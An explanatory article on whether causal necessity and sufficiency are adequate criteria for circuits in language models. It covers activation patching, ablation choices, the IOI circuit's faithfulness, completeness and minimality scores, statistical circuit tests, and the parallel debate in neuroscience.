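# Are causal necessity and sufficiency adequate criteria for circuits that explain model behaviour?

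## Circuits, ablation and activation patching

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying a circuit, a small part of the network that they think produces it. They usually test whether the circuit is necessary by removing it and checking whether the behaviour gets worse, and whether it is sufficient by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour remains.

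Researchers test whether part of a model is necessary for a behaviour by removing it to see if the behaviour disappears, and whether it is sufficient by checking if it can reproduce the behaviour alone. Li and Subramani (2026) argue in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that these tests show little about whether the model relies on the same parts across examples of a task, or whether those parts are specific to that task. To judge this argument, readers need to know what researchers remove from a model, what they put in its place and how they measure the effect on the behaviour.

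### The transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), then updates each vector through a stack of layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions, so a head working at the last word of a sentence can bring in information from a name near the beginning. The MLP block transforms the information at each position separately. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), MLP blocks also often retrieve factual knowledge. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for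 a total of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks.

None of these parts overwrites the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a channel that all the parts share. If we leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

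where $h_0$ is the vector that the token started with, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

Because the contributions add up, an early head's output can reach every later part directly, not only the layer above. This lets researchers draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from one node to another wherever the first's output can feed into the second. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the input to the logits. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in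 *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use the word as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They accept that the circuit found depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures the match.

Attention heads and whole MLP blocks are called components. Neurons are smaller units within the MLP blocks. An MLP block expands its input vector into a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size. Each entry in the long list is a neuron. The five models in Li and Subramani's main experiments have between 234 and 1,188 components and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

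Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations (the numbers its units output on a given input) as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will represent a single concept. A circuit can then have features as its nodes. However, the reconstruction is imperfect and leaves an error term that nobody can interpret.

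Circuit research may not need learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are". About 200 neurons were enough to match the full model's behaviour almost perfectly, and the neuron circuits were as small as the feature circuits. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the MLP block's output instead of its larger set of hidden activations. Circuits built from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from the output.

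### A task and a score

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced along with a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The model receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A simple procedure gives the right answer: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so that only the pattern of names could determine the answer.

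The model's score is its logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive score means that the right name is more probable than the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the probability of the right name averaged only 49%, because many other words, such as "the" or "his", could also come next.

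*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives two reasons for measuring the logit difference rather than the probability. First, the residual stream is a sum, so each component adds a certain amount to the logit difference, and these amounts can be compared. Probabilities are harder to compare because adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Second, the logit difference cancels out the effect of any component that only makes names in general more likely, because such a component raises "Mary" and "John" alike. However, damage that pushes the model towards random guessing can lower the logit of a wrong answer, which looks like an improvement on this measure.

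### Removing an activation, or swapping it

To ablate a unit is to overwrite its activation while the rest of the model runs as usual, so that its normal contribution disappears. Something has to go in its place, and researchers have three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some reference set of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it takes on a different input.

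Wang and colleagues tried zero ablation and found the results noisy. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later parts of the model may depend on an activation staying near its usual average. They instead replaced activations with their means over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes information that varies across those sentences, such as which name a head is passing on, and keeps information that stays constant, such as the fact that it is passing on a name. The choice among the three kinds of ablation can change which circuit a study finds.

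Resample ablation is one form of a more general technique, activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. This gives more control than zeroing an activation. When a model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Zeroing an activation removes all of this information. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying in activations from "The Louvre is in", which changes only the landmark.

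*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. The runs for a single attention head on the IOI task are as follows.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The researcher stores the output of every head. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is positive.
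2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same sentence with one name changed: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", so the same logit difference comes out negative.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted sentence again, but when the computation reaches the chosen head the researcher replaces that head's output with the one from the clean run. Everything after that point proceeds normally from the altered value.

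The effect of the patch is the share of the gap that it closes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The effect typically falls between 0 and 1. If the logit difference were 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run, the effect would be 0.5, meaning that patching this one head reversed half of the drop caused by the corruption. Repeating the patched run for each of the 144 heads shows which ones matter. Path patching, a variant, does the same for single edges by letting the copied activation reach only one chosen recipient.

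Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test which ones the model needs to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two methods are not symmetric. Suppose that a component C produces the right answer only when both A and B feed it the right input. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Restoring only one of them does not restore the behaviour, so denoising one component at a time misses both. If C needs the right input from only one of the two, denoising finds both and noising one component at a time misses both. How important a component looks therefore depends on how it connects to others, which is what the researcher is trying to find out.

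The choice of corrupted input matters as much as the direction of patching. Zhang and Nanda swap the repeated name for the other one, as above. Hanna and colleagues replace it with a third name, such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. A name still occurs twice after the swap but not after the replacement, so the two corruptions can pick out different heads. Because patching traces only the difference between two prompts, it misses any component that does the same thing on both, however much the task depends on it.

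### Automated discovery

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, working back from the logits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC. It works from the output towards the input, testing each node's incoming edges one at a time by patching in the corrupted activation. If this shifts the model's predictions by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the algorithm needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests, which takes a lot of compute as models grow.

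Attribution methods replace all those runs with an estimate. For each unit they take the difference between its corrupted and its clean activation and multiply it by the gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as the activation changes:

$$\text{score} = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation and $L$ is the task metric, such as the logit difference. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every unit at once. The researcher then ranks the units by the size of their scores, keeps the top few per cent, and tests them by running the model with everything else ablated. Hanna and colleagues selected edges, aiming for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. Li and Subramani selected nodes separately for each example,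 then built the task's circuit from the nodes that recur in a given share of the examples.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes only small changes. If the score is flat around the clean activation, a unit's estimated effect will be near zero even when actually patching it would change the score a lot. Hanna and colleagues address this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points (five in their experiments) on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs.

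*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a steadier signal. It computes this signal by treating some nonlinear steps, such as the attention pattern, as constants during the backward pass. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large on the IOI task, the plain gradient estimate had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, compared with 0.956 for relevance patching.

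These methods still need a suitable comparison. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP-IG and related methods require a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one, which is easy to write for a template like IOI and much harder for ordinary text. Arora and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing each activation with zero. *Beyond Patching* also observes that some versions rank edges by how far the output probabilities drift from the full model's, the same quantity researchers later use to grade the finished circuit. A high grade then partly reflects how the search selected the edges, so it is weaker independent evidence that the circuit is the mechanism.

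### What researchers want from a circuit

Circuits are appealing partly because they help us understand how a model works. Wang and colleagues matched groups of attention heads in GPT-2 small to the steps of the procedure for indirect object identification (IOI). Some heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. They also hoped for practical benefits, such as better predictions of how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs and a way to find and repair its errors.

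Arora and colleagues connect circuits to the oversight of AI systems, since a circuit may reveal reasoning steps that a model does not state. In one case study, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons that represented the intermediate step, from city to state, and changed the model's answer by adjusting them.

A circuit must meet different requirements for each of these uses. A description of how a model solves IOI is little worse if some of the same heads also help with arithmetic. Shared heads matter more to someone who wants to switch off one behaviour without affecting others, and predictions about new inputs depend on the model using the same circuit for them. The usual tests of necessity and sufficiency use examples of a single task, so they do not directly measure effects on other behaviours or whether the model uses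 the same circuit on new inputs. Barez and colleagues describe the field's aims as evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour, but warn that mechanistic analysis does not guarantee reliable control.

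## What it means for a circuit to be necessary or sufficient

Both tests compare a full model with an ablated version of it. Let $M$ be the model, $S$ a circuit inside it, and $F$ the average score over a set of prompts, such as the average logit difference on IOI sentences. $F(M)$ is the score of the intact model. $F(S)$ is the score that remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and $F(M \setminus S)$ is the score that remains after they ablate the circuit itself. The two criteria are then

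$$\text{sufficiency: } F(S) \approx F(M) \qquad\qquad \text{necessity: } F(M \setminus S) \approx 0$$

where 0 stands for the score of a model that cannot do the task. For a logit difference, 0 means that the model has no preference between the two names.

A circuit can be necessary without being sufficient, and the reverse is also possible. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) gives a typical case of each. A circuit that performs only one step of a task is necessary but not sufficient if nothing else in the model performs that step. If a circuit does the whole task but another part of the model can do it too, the circuit is sufficient but not necessary. The paper also notes that the whole model is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so meeting both criteria means little unless the circuit is small.

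### A toy network

We can check these cases in a toy network whose units each have the value 1 when intact and 0 when ablated. Suppose first that the network has two units, A and B, and outputs $\max(A, B)$. When intact, it outputs 1. Ablating B leaves the output at $\max(1, 0) = 1$, so {A} is sufficient. Ablating only A also leaves it at $\max(0, 1) = 1$, so {A} is not necessary.

Now add two more units, C and D, and let the network perform two tasks:

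$$\text{task 1} = C \cdot \max(A, B) \qquad\qquad \text{task 2} = C \cdot D$$

The table lists some candidate circuits for task 1. A circuit passes both tests if the first score is 1 and the second is 0.

| Circuit | Task 1, circuit alone | Task 1, circuit ablated | Task 2, circuit ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {A, C} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| {B, C} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
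| {A, B, C} | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both {A, C} and {B, C} pass the tests of necessity and sufficiency. A researcher who finds {A, C} first has no sign that B can do the same job as A. Ablating either circuit also destroys task 2, because both tasks need C. {A, B} is the only set in the table whose ablation would switch off task 1 without affecting task 2, but it fails the test of sufficiency.

The two tests also have to concern the same behaviour. Chang and Bergen looked for small sets of parameters, or subnetworks, that make bigram predictions, which predict each next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to match true bigram predictions closely (a correlation of 0.959). Ablating such subnetworks damaged the models so badly that they only repeated one frequent token. Chang and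 Bergen describe the subnetworks as necessary and sufficient for basic next-token predictions, but they showed sufficiency for bigram predictions and necessity for language modelling in general. In the toy network, this would be like showing that {A, C} is sufficient for task 1 and necessary for task 2.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit by three criteria they devised, which most later work has adopted or adapted. The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven classes.

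| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same thing by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
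| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push against the name they attend to, which lowers the model's confidence |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

Faithfulness is the gap between the circuit's score and the model's:

$$|F(M) - F(S)|$$

A small gap means the circuit's score is close to the full model's. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 and the full model's score was 3.56, so the circuit recovered about 87% of the model's logit difference. This figure depends on the kind of ablation and on which components count as outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all the MLP blocks running. When they ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore measures how well the 26 heads and the MLP blocks perform together.

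Faithfulness is the usual measure of sufficiency, but the two differ slightly. A circuit that outperformed the full model on the task would be sufficient but less faithful, because its score would not match the model's. This can happen in practice, since the negative name movers lower the score and a circuit without them may do better.

A small gap does not show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues compared their full circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few others. The naive circuit's gap was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. But the backup heads still matter, because when the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, other heads took over the copying and the logit difference fell by only 5%. This is an example of self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate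 for an ablated part.

The completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when researchers remove the same parts from both. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the incompleteness score

$$|F(S \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small. If $K$ is empty, this is the faithfulness gap. If $K$ is the whole circuit, it compares the model without the circuit to an empty circuit, which is the test of necessity. A complete circuit is therefore both sufficient and necessary, as Chang and Bergen also conclude. The reverse does not hold. In the toy network, take the circuit {A, C} and remove A. The circuit that remains, {C}, scores 0 on task 1, but the network without A still scores 1 because B takes over. The incompleteness score is 1, as large as it can be. The same happens to {B, C} when B is removed. Only {A, B, C} responds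 like the network whatever $K$ is.

A 26-head circuit has more than 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues instead removed random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built by a greedy search that added one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as large as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores for their circuit and large ones for the naive circuit. But the greedy search, their strictest test, showed that the full IOI circuit is incomplete too. It found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's average logit difference of 3.56, and scores about as high for the naive circuit. These subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

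Minimality requires the circuit to contain no redundant parts. For every part $v$ of the circuit, there must be some subset $K$ of the other parts such that removing $v$ makes a large difference once $K$ is gone:

$$|F(S \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(S \setminus K)|$$

The subset $K$ is needed because components can back each other up. In {A, B, C}, removing A lowers the score from 1 to 0 if B has already been removed, but changes nothing otherwise, so testing A alone would make it look redundant. For most heads in the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues chose the head's own class as $K$. With their choices of $K$, removing any head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, although some heads changed it by little more than that.

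### Problems with the formal criteria

Because testing completeness takes so much computation, some later researchers use the word for something simpler. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues measure completeness by how much removing the circuit damages the model, which is the same as testing necessity. They chose this measure because a small sample of subsets can give an unreliable result.

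They also explain why the smallest circuit depends on whether we select for faithfulness or for damage when the circuit is removed. They distinguish three ways for parts to combine: an AND gate needs all of its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit with the best faithfulness includes every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage includes every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate. In the toy network, the maximum is an OR gate and the multiplication is an AND gate, so the smallest faithful circuits for task 1 are {A, C} and {B, C}, whereas removing {C} alone is enough to destroy performance on the task.

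Measuring damage reveals some missing backups. If the output is just $\max(A, B)$, removing {A} does no damage, so a researcher would know to look for B. But in task 1, removing {A, C} destroys performance because C is gone, so the damage doesn't reveal B. Wang and colleagues' definition does reveal it, because it also involves removing A without C.

Their definitions have problems of their own. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, show that some circuits satisfy all three criteria despite containing parts that do nothing useful. Their example carries over to the toy network. Add two units, P and Q, that always cancel out:

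$$\text{task 1} = C \cdot \max(A, B) + P - Q$$

The intact network still outputs 1, and {A, B, C} is still faithful, complete and minimal, but so is {A, B, C, P, Q}. Removing only P changes the output from 1 to 0, and removing only Q changes it from 1 to 2, so each counts as essential even though together they contribute nothing.

The circuit {A, B, C, P} outputs 2 instead of 1, so it is unfaithful and therefore incomplete. Removing P makes it complete, although "incomplete" ordinarily means that something is missing. Minimality also depends on how finely the researcher divides the model into units. The larger circuit is minimal when P and Q are separate units, but not when they are treated as one, because removing that combined unit changes nothing.

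The example relies on zero ablation. P and Q never change, so replacing either with its mean would have no effect, and neither would look essential. The problem would return under mean ablation if the two units varied from prompt to prompt but still cancelled out. Niels and Iván suggest testing minimality for groups of parts as well as single ones. This would solve the problem here, because removing P and Q together never changes the output. However, the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, as it does when testing completeness.

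A better formula cannot settle whether an explanation should include backup parts at all. Completeness requires them, which makes sense for someone who wants to switch a behaviour off, since any backup left in place would preserve the behaviour. But a part that only becomes active after an ablation is arguably irrelevant to a description of what the model does when nobody interferes with it.

### Matters of degree

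In trained networks, scores are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so researchers have to choose a threshold. The IOI circuit's 87% leaves 13% unexplained, and the definition of faithfulness doesn't specify how large a gap is acceptable.

The scores are also averages, so large differences between the circuit and the model on individual prompts can cancel out. Suppose a model scores 3 on each of two prompts, and a circuit scores 1 on one and 5 on the other. Both average 3, so the gap $|F(M) - F(S)|$ is 0, even though the circuit is off by 2 on each prompt. Some later studies avoid this by measuring the gap on each prompt and then averaging.

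Any average also applies only to the prompts that went into it. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to write sentences that would confuse GPT-2 small. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they repeated the other name too, by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" just before John hands over the gift. The average logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This supports the circuit as an explanation, because it led to a correct prediction about unfamiliar inputs. But on the new sentences the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover, and we cannot infer from the 87% how well the circuit would match the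 model there.

### Running a circuit alone, or swapping its activations

Some studies measure sufficiency without running the circuit alone. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia 1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. It used pairs of sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "is" and "are". Its score, the agreement gap $G$, is the log probability of the verb that suits the first opening minus that of the verb that suits the second. $G$ averaged 3.48 on the first opening of each pair and −3.48 on the second.

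They used attribution scores and some manual selection to build a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head. To test necessity, they replaced the circuit's activations with their averages and measured how much of the gap disappeared. It fell to 0.76:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{ablated}}}{G_{\text{first}}} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

To test sufficiency, they ran the model on the first sentence but gave the circuit its activations from the second. If the circuit controls agreement, the model should now prefer "are". The gap moved to −2.29:

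$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{first}} - G_{\text{second}}} = \frac{3.48 + 2.29}{3.48 + 3.48} \approx 83\%$$

For comparison, they applied the same tests to all the neurons in the layers and positions the circuit runs through, plus the same head. This set has about 6,000 times as many neurons but scored only slightly higher, at 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency. On sentences from Wikipedia, the small circuit still scored 73% for necessity and 82% for sufficiency.

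Yao and colleagues chose swapping because it is hard to say what lies "outside" a circuit, especially when the candidate is a single head. However, swapping is a weaker test than running the circuit alone, because the rest of the model still processes the first sentence and can supply anything the two sentences have in common. Suppose a unit like C in the toy network has the same activation for "key" and "keys". Swapping it has no effect, so a circuit that omits it can still score highly, even though no circuit could do the task alone without it.

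Chang and Bergen object to testing a circuit inside the full model because the circuit may depend on computation elsewhere in the model. The agreement circuit probably does. Yao and colleagues left out the first MLP block because ablating it damages the whole model, and they suspect that this block determines whether the subject is singular or plural. Their 83% is good evidence that the circuit carries this information to the verb, but it does not show that 18 neurons and one head could produce agreement by themselves. They also do not claim that the circuit is complete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry part of the signal.

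### Stricter statistical tests

In 2024 researchers also tried to replace informal cut-offs with statistical tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, began with three strict ones:

- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins between 40% and 60% of the time.
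- **Independence:** If the circuit contains everything relevant to the task, the scores of the model without it should be unrelated to the full model's scores. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are statistically independent.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To see what an irrelevant edge looks like, the researchers added a random path to the circuit, removed one of its edges and recorded the change, repeating this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis for each real edge is that its effect is larger than 90% of these changes.

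Studies are usually designed to reject a null hypothesis, but all three null hypotheses here describe an ideal circuit, so rejecting one counts against the circuit and failing to reject it counts as a pass. The caption of the paper's main results table states the opposite, but the definitions and p-values show that the caption is wrong. A pass can be weak evidence, because a test with too little data will rarely reject even a false null hypothesis. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw.

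They tested six circuits. Two were synthetic, built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights, so the true circuit was known in advance. The other four came from earlier research on trained models. Among these, the induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the Greater-Than circuit completes a war's end date, as in the earlier example.

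| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Synthetic | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Counting the share of one token | Synthetic | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 2-layer transformer | Fail (wins 3%) | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 4-layer transformer | Fail (wins 10%) | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | Fail (wins 24%) | Fail | Fail |
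| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Fail (wins 7%) | Fail | Fail |

The synthetic circuits passed all three tests, although they were bound to pass the equivalence test because their scores are identical to the full model's by construction. No circuit from a trained model passed all three, and the two from GPT-2 small passed none. The docstring circuit's one pass is doubtful because, according to the paper's appendix, it failed the minimality test and fewer than half of its edges could be distinguished from irrelevant ones.

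Shi and colleagues then removed edges from the circuits one after another, starting with those that mattered least. They could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's without any loss of faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in the IOI circuit contributed something, because the two tests differ. Wang and colleagues tested heads, and could remove other heads first so that a backup's contribution would show. Shi and colleagues' minimality test removes single edges from an otherwise intact circuit. In the toy network, A's edge would be redundant in {A, B, C} by this test, whereas A would be kept under Wang and colleagues' criterion. Some of the "unnecessary" edges may therefore belong to backups.

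A circuit can fall short of the ideal and still have value, so Shi and colleagues added two less strict tests that compare it with random circuits. In these tests the null hypothesis is unfavourable to the circuit, so rejecting it is a success. The sufficiency test asks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The results show that the four circuits below are clearly not arbitrary pieces of the model. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed against random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits passed against random circuits containing 30%.

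A circuit passes the other lenient test, partial necessity, if removing it does more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could also include parts of the circuit being tested, only the docstring circuit failed.

When Shi and colleagues made the random circuits larger, however, they found that for IOI and Greater-Than, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set them to zero. The reason is probably that replacing every activation amounts to running the model on the corrupted prompt, which still gives a coherent answer. Replacing only the circuit's activations mixes two runs, which can move the output further from normal than the corrupted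 prompt does alone. The amount of damage is therefore a poor guide to how much a circuit contributes, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to judge a circuit by.

These tests can show that a circuit beats chance, that some of its edges are unnecessary, or that the rest of the model still carries information about the task. They cannot resolve the problem in the original toy network. Run alone, {A, C} scores exactly the same on task 1 as the full network. Without {A, C}, the network always scores 0, and a constant score is unrelated to anything else. Removing the contribution of either A or C destroys performance on the task. {A, C} therefore meets all three strict standards, and so does {B, C}. A completeness test would show that each circuit is missing a unit. But {A, B, C}, which is complete for task 1, still contains C, so ablating it also destroys performance on task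 2. Detecting a lack of what Li and Subramani call specificity requires measuring the other task.

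## The dispute over necessity and sufficiency in biology

Neuroscientists tested for necessity and sufficiency in animals decades before anyone did so in language models. *The command neuron concept* (Kupfermann and Weiss, 1978) proposed a strict definition of a command neuron, a single cell that triggers a whole behaviour. To apply the definition, researchers first record how the cell fires during the behaviour. To test necessity, they then remove the cell and check that the usual stimulus no longer produces the behaviour. To test sufficiency, they make the cell fire in its normal pattern and check that the complete behaviour occurs.

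Few single neurons meet both criteria. A later critique, summarised in The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018), counts only three: one in the lobster, one in the sea slug *Aplysia* and one in the fruit fly. Kupfermann and Weiss also allowed a group of neurons to meet the criteria together when no single member does, and most claims today concern groups. Researchers often switch these groups on or off with optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light.

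This test of sufficiency is weaker than running a circuit alone, because it leaves the rest of the animal's brain working. It is closer to activation patching, which also leaves the rest of the model working.

### Is the phrase a misuse of logic?

Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that biologists should stop calling genes and neurons "necessary and sufficient". Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reject the argument, but set it out in detail:

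1. In logic, a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for something is equivalent to it. Every square is a polygon with four equal sides and four equal angles, and every such polygon is a square.
2. Experiments do not establish equivalence. If one gene is sufficient for a process, other genes may be sufficient too. If a gene is necessary in one experiment, the process might still occur without it under other conditions.
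3. Biologists who use the phrase therefore claim more than they have shown.

The Yoshiharas recommend "indispensable and inducing" instead of "necessary and sufficient". They also object that "sufficient" suggests nothing else is needed, and that "necessary" can describe a trivial role. For example, destroying the neurons that move an animal's legs might make it less aggressive only because it has less energy.

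Anderson and Sternberg reply that the example of the square is a matter of definition, whereas geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. In one, they disable a gene and the process stops. In the other, they increase the gene's activity and the process occurs in excess, or where it normally would not. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient means that a piece of DNA in a test tube of water could carry out the process. Replacing "necessary" with "indispensable" only substitutes one shorthand for another. They have the better case on wording, since calling a gene "indispensable" is as strong a claim as calling it "necessary".

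Anderson and Sternberg do accept one problem with groups of neurons. Silencing a group may stop a behaviour because of some members, while stimulating the group may start it because of others. This could happen even with the single pair of neurons that controls feeding in fruit flies. Activating one of the two might be enough to start feeding, while stopping it might require silencing both. They would call such neurons "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". The circuit {A, B, C} in the toy network has the same ambiguity. Ablating C alone destroys performance on task 1, so the circuit would pass the test of necessity whatever A and B did.

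To address trivial roles, they distinguish permissive causes from instructive ones. A car will not run without petrol, but a fuller tank does not make it go faster, so petrol is permissive. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder changes the speed. Removing either stops the car, so only an experiment that increases the cause can distinguish them. Similarly, in a network, researchers would have to vary a unit's activation by degrees instead of ablating it, and check whether the output changes with it.

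Both sides agree that a failed test of necessity proves little. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the brain's memory system. Several studies had argued that animals can retrieve memories without it, yet activating it can be sufficient for retrieval. Researchers who relied on the earlier studies alone might never have tested whether it was sufficient.

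### Intervening and explaining

Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, raises a deeper objection by distinguishing what neuroscientists do, say and mean. Suppose a researcher activates a circuit in a cat's brain and the cat chases a mouse. The researcher has reproduced chasing in one laboratory setting, says the circuit is sufficient for chasing, and means that it explains chasing.

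Gomez-Marin thinks that both steps go too far. Activating the circuit was sufficient only because everything else needed was already in place, just as flipping a switch lights a room only if the wiring and the bulb work. Necessity is also conditional, since removing the circuit blocked the behaviour in these circumstances but might not in others. Even a correct causal claim may explain little, because we can control a system by knowing which action gives the result we want without knowing why it does. Gomez-Marin adds that most of these results are averages over trials and animals, so they may not hold for each individual. Similarly, circuit scores that average over prompts may not hold for each prompt.

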